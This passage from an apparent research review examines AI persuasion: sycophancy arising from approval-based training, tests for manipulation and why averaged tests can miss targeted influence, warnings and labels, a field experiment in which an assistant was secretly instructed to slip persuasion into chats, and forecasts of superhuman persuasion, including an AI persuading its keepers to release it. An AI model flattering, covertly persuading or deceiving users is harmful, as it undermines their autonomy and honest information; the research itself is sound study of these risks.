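Developers can reply that nobody trains an assistant on raw approval alone. They also reward accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and much of the feedback comes from paid annotators. This is a good reply to the claim that targeting is inevitable because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. It can therefore learn tricks that work on people in general, but not ones aimed at an individual's weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to invite harmful deference and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose among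 32 replies to each. This selection hardly changed the share of replies that encouraged such deference. That is better than raw approval would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage these replies.

Some developers have also found approval to be a poor training signal for their own purposes. Meta's team for social chatbots tried models that predict thumbs-up ratings and whether a user will continue the conversation. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward because the chatbot could exploit them too easily, for example by flattering people at the end of a chat. The team made annotators' preferences the main reward and used the predictions only to help select training examples. But its goal was still to increase use of the chatbots, and the best new versions raised one measure of use by 19.4%. Replacing the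 signal removes an easy way for the chatbot to exploit its reward, but the incentive to influence users remains if influence also keeps them talking.

Rewarding long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give such satisfaction heavy weight. This should discourage flattery that users later resent. But Bob is satisfied in the long term, and the theorem by Carroll and colleagues implies that a longer horizon can make changing someone's preferences more worthwhile. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It tracks several kinds of user behavior over different periods, so that developers can notice when one signal rises at the expense of the others.

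The other response is to test models before release. OpenAI's tests before the April update didn't specifically measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the company went ahead because early users liked the model. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems. Developers can also test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, measured changes in people's beliefs and behavior in conversations about public policy, finance and health in three countries.

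These tests should catch a model that flatters or misleads everyone, but they can miss one that targets a few users, because they average across participants. If a model moved 2% of participants by 30 points and nobody else, the average effect would be 0.6 points, which few experiments are large enough to detect. A better test would give a model pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's signs of susceptibility, and compare its replies before and after training on approval. The conversations should resemble those used in training, because the targeted behavior may not appear anywhere else. Outsiders rarely have access to training conversations, so for now only the developers can run this test properly.

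## How far users recognize and resist AI influence

An AI model that manipulates everyone will lose approval if most users recognize the manipulation. Whether they do depends largely on their persuasion knowledge, which is what they believe about a persuader's aims and tactics and about how to cope with them. The term comes from a 1994 theory by the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. Someone who recognizes a sales pitch can argue with it, walk away, or decide that the seller has a point.

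The car buyer could know four things about the assistant's answer: that an AI wrote it, that it is meant to persuade, which tactic it uses (such as leaving out the problem of charging), and whose interest it serves. Knowing one doesn't mean knowing the others. Most chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, but few could find out whether a manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

Two of the ways people resist persuasion matter most here. Counterarguing is thinking of objections to the message, as when the buyer thinks, "But I park on the street." Reactance is the anger and opposition people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom to decide. It can include counterarguing, but people also counterargue calmly. Reactance protects people against pushy messages, true or false, but offers little protection against a polite falsehood.

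### Labels that identify an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. Among older participants, however, messages labeled as AI-written raised support about 3 points less than those labeled as human-written.

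A label made no difference in live conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

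This can't be the whole explanation, because only 31% of the readers who saw no label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues thought an AI had written their message. Many readers must have learned something from the label, but it still had no measurable effect.

A likelier reason is that people can think less of a source and still find its argument convincing. The research review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which revealing AI authorship made readers rate the source as less competent, but didn't change their rating of the advice or their willingness to use it. If an assistant only asserts that the electric car is cheaper, the buyer has to decide whether to trust it, but if it sets out the price, fuel and maintenance costs, the buyer can follow the reasoning and compare the figures with what they already know.

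Suppose a message moves opinion by 10 points, 8 because of its arguments and 2 because readers trust the source. A label that reduces trust by a quarter would then lower the effect by half a point, too little for either experiment to detect.

The review also covers experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI, but such judgments poorly predict whether people actually change their minds.

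### Believing that the AI is a person

These label experiments leave open what happens when someone takes a chatbot for a human being, and the research on that question conflicts.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert descriptions. The contrast between the groups was weak, since only 45% of those given the "expert" description clearly described the expert as human afterward and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

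Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and did find a difference. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were chatting with an AI, and by about 13 among people who believed their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who knew their partner was an AI saw it as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

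Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and suspicious people may also be harder to persuade. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed, but these traits are weak indicators of suspicion. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI about health, or have become warier of it in general. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, describes a study that fits their result, in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the source was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT.

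*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), however, describes experiments in which people resisted a language model's arguments less when they knew it was an AI. Tomaino and Jung published the experiments under the same main title in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a model that tried to change their minds. Those who thought they were talking to another participant disagreed more openly, used more words such as "but" and "however," gave more reasons for their own view, and were less persuaded.

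Tomaino's explanation is that arguing strengthens a person's original opinion, because each reply requires another reason for it. In pilot studies, people rated AI as hard to persuade, often because they thought its position was built in, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Three results support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when they were told that the AI could be persuaded and when they had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI had no advantage when participants could not reply to its message, which agrees with the results for labeled policy messages.

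The findings may conflict because participants had different ideas of who the human was. Tomaino's participants believed they were disagreeing with an equal about a matter of taste, which many people enjoy. People have more reason to listen to an expert or a journalist discussing a factual question. Boissin and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often the two groups used words that connect arguments, so the tendency to argue less with an AI may not extend to every subject. Tomaino reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much they matter outside such experiments.

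An AI's way of writing might also reduce counterarguing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that participants in their 2026 expert comparison had less opportunity to question the AI's replies than the human persuaders' replies, because the AI's were long and fast. Opinions changed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, but after five to ten months the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders had kept 5% of theirs. The follow-up therefore does not support this idea.

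When users argue with an AI, it may respond with more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a model's answer to a business problem by challenging it. The harder they pushed, the more strongly the model defended its original answer. Users who want to test an answer may do better to check it elsewhere than to argue with the model.

### Warnings and disclosed aims

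People resist much more when they learn that an AI is trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its use of facts and evidence, and the order not to reveal its goal. Attitudes moved 6.3 points, half as much as without disclosure. Participants reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier, so they seem to have responded with skepticism more than reactance. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure.

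A general warning can work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a paragraph warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the warning cut attitude change nearly in half. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take had no significant additional effect, which is unsurprising because the side becomes obvious after a reply or two.

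The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale (−2.35 to 0.69). A warning can therefore make a message less persuasive while hardly changing people's opinion of AI. Disclosure that an AI wrote a message can also lower people's opinion of the source without making the message less persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how beliefs about an AI's political bias affect its ability to persuade. GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 American participants, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also showed OpenAI CEO Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Both versions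 made people more resistant to correction than a notice about bias in general did. People who saw the stronger version wrote more and argued more with the chatbot instead of ignoring it.

| What participants learned | Study | Reduction in attitude change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About zero |
| The chatbot is an AI and has instructions to persuade them | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |
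| Language models can be prompted to persuade and may be one-sided | Orchinik and Rand | 46% (33% to 58%) |
| ChatGPT's training data favors the party they oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| ChatGPT's training data favors that party, and OpenAI's chief may too | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The percentages come from different subjects and scales, so small differences between them mean little. They may also overstate the protection, because people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them may not want to admit that it succeeded, and so may report less change than took place. Measures of behavior would help settle this, but Orchinik and Rand combined their only one, a choice about a donation, with four survey questions. All these participants also saw the warning only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that a disclosure may lose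 some of its effect as people get used to it.

A bigger problem is that a warning can make people resist good information. In their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the chatbot to be truthful and to argue for the consensus view among academic economists. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Suppose an assistant would change a user's mind 100 times, 90 for the better and 10 for the worse. A warning that halves every effect might prevent 45 good changes and 5 bad ones. Such a warning does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong often enough or its errors are harmful enough.

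Ideally, people would learn to recognize particular tactics and resist only those. MIT Sloan advises companies to train employees to recognize an AI's persuasion tactics, but none of these experiments tested whether such training works better than a short warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure named a tactic, but always together with the chatbot's aim, so the effect of naming the tactic alone is unknown.

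Persuasive tactics are also harder to recognize in an AI than in a pushy salesperson. A persuasive model's facts and evidence look much like a good adviser's, and a user would need to know the subject to notice what is missing.

### What the law requires

European law has so far focused on telling users when they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know this. A label saying roughly the same thing had no effect in their experiment. The disclosure that worked also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, which goes beyond this requirement.

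A separate regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, requires political ads to be labeled as political and to name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain their main targeting criteria. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for rules that would. They say these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since a sponsor could otherwise misstate its purpose.

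Even a strict disclosure rule like this would miss influence that nobody intended. If a model has learned from users' approval ratings to flatter them, its developer has no persuasive instructions to reveal. The developer would have to test for flattery and then tell users what it found.

### Telling true claims from false ones

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them still have to judge whether its claims are accurate, and they seem to do this poorly. In the 2026 expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up." Their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

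Listeners would have struggled to do much better during the conversation. At two minutes per claim, checking all the unrestricted AI's roughly 37 claims would take about 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the conversation. A listener could check only the few claims that seemed to matter most, and might choose the wrong ones.

People misled by an AI may come away trusting AI more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model, which was allowed to lie, argued either for or against the theory and could shift average belief substantially in either direction. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. However,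 the largest changes of mind were more often away from the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. But disagreement is a poor sign of manipulation, because an honest assistant sometimes has to contradict its user, and a manipulative one can often have more influence by agreeing.

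### Whether resistance grows with experience

If people became harder to influence as they used AI more, but only because they had grown more suspicious of it, they would reject good advice along with bad. To resist only the bad advice, they would have to learn which answers are slanted, which requires finding out when an answer has misled them.

The car buyer may discover after a few months that charging on the street is a nuisance. The buyer can then tell that the assistant's answer left something out, but not whether the assistant was biased, made an honest mistake or didn't know where the buyer parked. The buyer also never learns how the other car would have worked out. People get even less feedback on political opinions. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a new policy may never see a result that clearly shows whether the chatbot was right.

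Even when users do discover that an answer was slanted, this may happen too rarely to teach them much. Suppose that one answer in 20 is slanted, and a user eventually discovers one slanted answer in 10. That is one discovery per 200 answers, or one every 40 weeks on average for a user who asks five important questions a week. Most of the other answers in that time would seem fine. If honest mistakes are equally common and equally likely to be discovered, half of the errors the user discovers will be unrelated to persuasion.

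Ordinary use tends to build trust. During the first four weeks of the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, before the hidden persuasion began, participants' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. It is reasonable to trust a useful tool more, but that trust doesn't help users notice if the tool later changes. The ratings of Claude discussed earlier suggest that users may even approve of answers that have misled them.

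Direct evidence on whether experience with AI helps people resist its influence is limited and mixed. Gallegos and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools more did not respond differently to the AI label. Claude's lead shrank during the quiz experiment, which suggests that people can adapt within a single session, although they may just have grown tired of its long messages. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their initial opinions through repeated conversations, which looks more like stability than growing resistance. The people most open to persuasion were those who trusted language models more and those who most enjoy thinking hard, so thoughtfulness alone may not offer much protection.

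Users' experience with AI also goes out of date. A user who has learned to look for invented sources is well prepared for a model that makes things up, but not for one that selects true facts to support one side. As models become more accurate, invented sources, the easiest warning sign, will disappear, while selective answers will remain just as hard to spot.

Users could learn much faster from each other and from outside checks than from their own conversations. Later corrections had an effect in the study by Costello and colleagues, which suggests that people will listen when someone else has found the slant. But if they hear only that AI can't be trusted, they will probably discount whatever it tells them, as people did after the general warnings. A more useful correction would identify the subject, the slant and the facts left out, so the car buyer knows to ask about charging and can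 still use the figures on running costs.

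## How laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use

An experiment on persuasion guarantees that a persuasive conversation takes place. Researchers pay people to discuss a set subject and usually ask for their opinion a few minutes later, so the result measures persuasive skill. In ordinary use the subject may never come up, and if it does, the effect may fade before the person votes or buys anything. An assistant's realized influence on a topic, meaning the average lasting change across all its users, is roughly a product:

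realized influence ≈ chance of a conversation on the topic × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose an assistant moves opinion on electric car subsidies by 10 points per conversation, one user in 20 discusses the subject with it before an election, and 40% of the effect remains on election day. The average change among its users is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

The formula is rough because the three factors affect each other. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. An assistant that forces a topic into conversations to reach more people may annoy them and persuade them less.

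### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on the whole product comes from a field experiment that Velez and colleagues published in November 2026. It tested what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions, in a subtler way than the case of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025. Grok had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was too blatant to go unnoticed.

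The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it, and could import a summary of their preferences from their existing assistant. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

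| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view of a universal basic income when the topic fit | Impressions of autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against their view of a basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |

When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the hidden instructions told the model to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. Every participant could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

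By the end, hidden persuasion had moved support by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the assistant argued for, or about 1 point on a 0-to-100 scale. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Hidden persuasion shifted votes on a ballot proposal by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 for the open conversation.

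### Why so little got through

The hidden-persuasion group had 92,308 conversations, and the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of them. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which increased the share to 60% by the end of the study. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks.

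AI would have had even fewer chances to influence users on political subjects other than the economy. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Low reach explains only part of the result. People assigned to hidden persuasion were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations per person reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

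The same models were persuasive in open conversations about basic income. In a separate test with 1,000 people, these conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But in the field, the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. So few words can hardly contain the dozens of claims that make AI persuasive in the laboratory.

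Fading seems to account for the rest. Some participants had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and among them the effect per person reached was about 0.14 standard deviations. If that is the effect of a fresh mention, about half of it must have faded for the average participant, and the product becomes

0.51 × 0.14 × 0.48 ≈ 0.034

So reach cut the effect roughly in half, fading halved it again, and the brevity of the mentions reduced it by more than either. This breakdown is rough because the 0.14 is an uncertain estimate (standard error 0.05) that comes from comparing people by what they happened to discuss that day, and the 0.48 is just the value that makes the numbers fit.

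### How far users noticed

On a five-point scale, participants exposed to hidden persuasion agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). A difference of 0.13 would result if one person in 15 answered two points higher and everyone else answered as before. The openly persuasive chat raised the sense of being persuaded about twelve times as much.

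Participants' trust in the assistant did not fall, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. Participants' use of the assistant did not drop measurably, but they were earning money for using it, so the experiment can't show whether people would leave.

Users would probably like a company's model less if it argued more forcefully. The researchers took 437 opening messages that had led to a hidden mention and generated a second reply to each under openly persuasive instructions. A reward model that predicts which replies users like scored the reply with the hidden mention higher in 67% of the pairs. A model trained on user approval might therefore learn to keep its persuasion brief and, as a result, weak.

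### What one topic and one assistant leave open

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and participants were paid and given suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on views about abortion or a presidential race.

Other features of the study made it harder for the assistant to persuade people. Its instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it to persuade. Participants had used it for only a month before the persuasion began, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. They were also an unusual group, since the researchers had emailed invitations to 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423.

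In this design, the assistant tries to influence people by slipping remarks about a chosen policy into conversations about something else. A company could instead slant answers to questions that users ask anyway. A smaller test in the same project is closer to this. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a favorable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, five times the effect of the hidden remarks about basic income. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard deviations.

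### How long opinions stay changed

Follow-up surveys directly measure how much of an effect lasts. In the 2025 conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The 2026 comparison with skilled persuaders had a longer follow-up, of 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over people had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5.

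The effect on giving was less durable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on donations. The difference between the two groups was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so the AI may still have had a small advantage.

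These figures suggest that opinions change back quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the remaining effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰), but the 2026 study found about 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The decline may slow because people forget most of the arguments within weeks, while a minority adopt the new view and keep it.

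### Whether repeated conversations add up

People talk to assistants again and again, so even an effect that mostly fades might accumulate. Suppose that a user has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, that each adds 10 points, and that 40% of what is left survives each month. Just after a conversation, the total approaches

10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …) = 10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 16.7 points

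The slower decline in the 2026 data gives a much larger total. If the share that remains falls in a straight line from 40% after one month to 14% after ten, the previous ten conversations together still contribute 27 points, and the eleventh brings the total to 37, which would move someone from 50 to 87 on the scale.

Both totals depend on the eleventh conversation being as persuasive as the first, which is hard to believe. By then, the user has heard the best arguments and probably some objections to them elsewhere, and users who are easily persuaded have already changed their minds.

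In the field experiment, Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and also found no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. But the groups differed by only about one passing remark, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a year of full conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Until someone tests it, multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of conversations is guesswork.

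### Campaigns that have to find an audience

Reaching people is hardest for a political campaign, because it has to interest people who did not ask to hear from it. Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two turns for the same pay but usually continued, so people can find such conversations engaging once they have started.

Few voters start conversations with a campaign's AI. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Vector Political, a company that sells the service, reported that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 5 to 20 long exchanges per 1,000 voters contacted. If each exchange moved the voter by 10 points, the average change among the 1,000 would be 0.05 to 0.2 points, before any of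 the effect faded.

Other campaigns did worse, including one Tadepalli cites in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. Persuasion isn't always the aim. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI," said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that his team used chatbots to make voters feel heard.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save with AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 once the price of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. With a million dollars, a campaign could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This advantage is real but modest, given that AI can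 write an argument for almost nothing.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than being persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, for digital content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

Tadepalli finds hardly any signs of AI persuasion in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

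The election result is weak evidence because a national swing has many causes, and the Republicans might have done worse without the ads. More importantly, the large laboratory effects come from conversations, and the ads, though made with AI, were not conversations. The influence operations are a better example of the attention problem. Several of them got no replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write some.

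Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined. But one of Linch's own examples shows that AI persuaded people outside the laboratory when it had their attention. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which ranked at about the 98th percentile of users. The accounts had an audience that wanted to argue, and they also lied, for instance by posing as a trauma counselor.

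A popular AI assistant already has people's attention, so the company behind it doesn't have to text strangers to get it. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey from this year. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information and that chatbots have recommended candidates.

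This is a good answer to the claim that nobody will listen, but people who use an assistant regularly may not discuss a given topic with it. Participants in the field experiment talked to their assistant every week, yet 40% of those in the hidden-persuasion group never saw any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, and 5.75% were about politics, policy and social issues of any kind. At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year about politics in the broad sense, and two or three about elections, even if every week were as close to an election as that one.

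Attention is a much smaller obstacle when users raise the subject themselves. The car buyer who asks the assistant which car to get has already started the conversation, wants a long, factual answer, and will read it closely. The fading of persuasive effects also matters less, because the buyer may sign within days, and changing their mind six months later won't undo the purchase. Most of the evidence for an attention bottleneck concerns politics, where people seldom ask and the decision is often far off. It is much weaker evidence about purchases, health or work, where people consult an assistant because they are about to decide.

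## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

People predicted superhuman persuasion years before any language model could beat a good debater. Their forecasts are hard to compare because "superhuman" can mean very different levels of skill.

### What "superhuman" can mean

In the narrowest sense, an AI is superhuman if it beats experts at one fixed task, such as changing a stranger's opinion in a short text conversation. Clark, in *Import AI 462* (2026), used the word "superpersuasion" for Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI out-persuades champion debaters. Tadepalli likewise calls the leading models superhuman "on paper."

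A broader sense of superhuman persuasion compares AI with the best people in many settings. In October 2026, Linch set out four rough tiers of ability. The lowest is the median person, and the second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. The third is the best people in each field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. The fourth is a superhuman persuader, who would be meaningfully better than these people in several important ways. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and lying as well as argument.

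In its most extreme sense, superhuman persuasion means being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. OpenAI used a similar standard in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model would reach the "Critical" level if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sets a lower bar that doesn't require "cognitive exploits," inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program.

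The evidence from 2026 shows superhuman persuasion only in the narrowest sense of the term, and even that lead disappeared when researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

Nobody has compared AI with the best people across negotiation, sales, long relationships and political organizing, so any claim about superhuman persuasion in this broader sense is a judgment call. In October, Linch placed AI between the median person and the median professional. That estimate still stands for the real world, but in December Linch rated AI higher in the laboratory, between professionals and the best humans. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models only about as fast as other office work, while software engineers, whose tasks AI often does at a professional level, adopted them much faster. Adoption rates are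 useful evidence, though a sales firm may also hold back because its customers dislike talking to bots. Linch expects most researchers in the field to give more weight to the experiments and rate current models higher.

No result comes close to superhuman persuasion in the extreme sense. The conversations about British petitions raised the signing rate by about 20 percentage points, while convincing almost anyone would mean raising it by nearly 100 points. Signing a petition also rarely goes against anyone's interest.

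### Forecasts from 2014 to 2023

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have. A system that could model human psychology far better than humans do might recruit supporters or persuade its keepers to release it from confinement. Current models, by contrast, have become more persuasive than experts mainly by supplying more information, and personal data has added little to their effect. These results don't test Bostrom's claim, which is about much more capable systems.

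Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Persuasion Tools*, proposed that AI would get better at persuasion through experience that no human could accumulate. Some strategies may work only after much refinement for a particular kind of listener. Kokotajlo imagines a system that has learned from millions of conversations which questions fluster a certain demographic group, and how to change the subject so that they agree a week later. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations is an early test of learning from experience. It added little to models that developers had already post-trained, which is some evidence against elaborate hidden strategies, although the data fell well short of millions of conversations.

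Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, with defenses improving too, and argued that small gains would still matter. If a group's messages spread at a 10% higher rate in each round of sharing, they reach 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds (1.1¹⁰), other things being equal. Progress so far looks gradual, but whether people's defenses have improved is less clear, because the warnings that work in experiments also make people resist good information.

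Beth Barnes made the most specific forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model. Barnes estimated the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress, could produce each of three systems at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans.

| System | What it would do to about half of the people who used it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
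| Highly competent persuader | Make them trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it might lie and show them fake videos | 15% |
| Companion | Form an emotional bond over some months and affect their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred source of advice over friends on things they can't check, and filter the news they see | 30% |

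Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up," but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Most persuasion today involves little personal attention, because a campaign can't give every voter hours of conversation. Partners and friends probably influence people far more than advertisements do. AI could provide that kind of attention even if it were no better than a person at using it to persuade.

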